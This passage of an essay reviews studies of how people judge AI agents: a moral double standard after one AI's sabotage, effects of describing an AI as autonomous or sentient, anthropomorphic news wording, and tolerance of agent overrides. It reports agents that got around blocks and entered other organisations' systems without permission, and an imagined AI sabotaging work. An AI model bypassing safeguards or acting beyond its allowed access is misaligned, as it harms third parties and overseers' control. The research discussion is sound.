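| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
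| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

One bad assistant lowered people's opinion of assistants of the same kind, and the effect was not reliably larger for chatbots than for humans. But one bad AI also lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, while one bad human did not reliably change their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people know how varied humans are but tend to see AIs as alike.

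The double standard is in how far opinions move. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants still expected less immorality from AIs in general than from humans in general. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of AIs, which a single story can lower.

If this carries over to the 2026 incidents, people who have read about the Medicare agent may be less willing to assume that the next AI had a good reason. That could matter for cases like the weather scene, where participants had to guess the motive. But sabotage committed to get an excuse to fall behind is plainly selfish, and no participants read about an AI that broke a rule for a good reason. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading, so we don't know how long the effect lasts.

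Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18% of the people they recruited for failing a question about whether the assistant was a human or an AI. They think some readers may have had trouble with a story about an AI that behaves like an employee. Banks encountered similar disbelief, and news about real agents may make such stories easier to follow.

### Telling people that an AI is autonomous

People may judge real agents differently just because they know these agents can act independently. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested how such knowledge affects opinions in four experiments with 2,702 US adults, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Each participant read about an imaginary office assistant, Corion, described as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

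The autonomous Corion could switch itself on at any time. In one example, it switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. This is arguably a mild override, since Corion's job was to calculate and nobody had asked it to stop.

In the first experiment, participants rated the autonomy of the autonomous version at about 75 out of 100, compared with 12 for a version that could never turn itself on. But those who read about the autonomous version rated AI in general only about half a point more harmful on a seven-point scale. The effect appeared again in both later experiments that varied autonomy, though it was tiny in the largest, which had 1,451 people. Autonomy did not affect support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments, but it made people somewhat more inclined to think that AIs deserve to be treated with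 respect.

Learning that an AI can act independently therefore seems to alarm people slightly but create little demand for a ban. How the AI uses its independence may matter much more. Pauketat and colleagues didn't ask whether Corion had done wrong by abandoning its calculations, or who was to blame, so their experiments can't show whether autonomy makes people less forgiving of an override.

Descriptions of sentience had less consistent effects. They made AI seem more harmful in the second experiment but not in the third or fourth. Support for bans rose in the second, fell in the third and didn't change in the fourth. News about AI may have changed people's responses, since the third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT. The third experiment also explicitly separated sentience from autonomy, which may have confused people who think of them together. The fourth experiment removed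 the labels separating the two, and sentience still didn't make AI seem more harmful. If the news did change people's responses, studies of imaginary AIs, including Banks's interviews, can go out of date quickly.

### Whether it matters how journalists describe an agent

People might blame an AI more when told that an agent "refused to take no for an answer" than when told that a program continued sending requests after an error. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like wording has such effects. Between January and May 2026, they surveyed 815 people in the US before and after a reading session. Most read articles about either language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like wording. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think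 and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

Participants read short scenarios and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for the harm. They also said whether they agreed with statements about losing control, such as that people might be unable to turn off a very advanced AI. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on any responsibility ranking or on fears about losing control. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user's ranking, the AI's ranking and fears about losing control.

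Another 97 of the participants read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence favoured little or no change in how responsible they thought users and developers were, and was inconclusive for the AI itself. Alarming news may therefore make people more pessimistic about AI without changing whom they hold responsible. No comparison group read something neutral about the same subject, so these before-and-after differences are weaker evidence than the comparison of wordings.

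These results are some evidence that judgements of agents don't depend heavily on a journalist's choice of verbs. But the articles explained how technologies work, and none described an agent that had just broken into something. Wording may matter more when readers are deciding whether a particular act was deliberate. Hou and colleagues also point out that one session can't show the effect of reading such language every day for years.

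### Tolerance or a stricter demand for permission

One argument for expecting people to become more tolerant is that those who use an agent every day already have much of the context that Banks's participants wanted. They know what they asked for, what the agent usually does and whether they can undo its actions. Mittal and colleagues also found that experienced users took failures they had lived through less seriously. People who deal with many agents may also learn to tell them apart and stop holding one agent's misconduct against the rest.

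Surveys of experienced users may overstate approval, however, because people who were badly upset by an agent may have stopped using it, leaving the more tolerant ones to answer. Those who remain may also have got used to being overridden without approving of it.

Real harm might instead make people insist more firmly on permission. When the scene is imaginary, a generous reader can assume that the agent meant well and that things ended well. The reports about OpenAI's agents leave less room for that, because the agents bypassed safeguards for routine tasks, and the organisations affected had never agreed to deal with them. Context can also make an act look worse, and someone who learns that the Medicare agent had already run into blocks will probably think less of it.

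The reported harm was limited in some cases. The Australian website held no individual claims, and the US agencies' data was public. If people judge machines largely by outcomes, as Hidalgo and colleagues concluded, many might forgive an unauthorised visit that hurt nobody, though others would say that OpenAI was lucky.

Both expectations could be right about different overrides. A person might let their own assistant ring the airport without asking and still want strict limits on agents that enter other people's systems. They know their own assistant, benefit from what it does and bear most of the risk, whereas the other agents belong to strangers and somebody else bears the risk. If so, wider use of agents would make people more relaxed about small overrides on their own behalf, while each new break-in would make them more insistent that agents get permission when third parties are involved.

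A direct test would give all participants the same account of an agent that gets around a block, but tell half that it really happened and half that it was invented. Researchers could also vary whether the agent belongs to the participant or to a stranger, and whether it was looking for spending figures or trying to warn a hospital about contaminated medicine. They would need to ask separately whether the agent did wrong and who was to blame. If the verdicts were the same for the real and invented versions, Banks's interviews would be a better guide to how people judge real agents than their unrealistic setting suggests.
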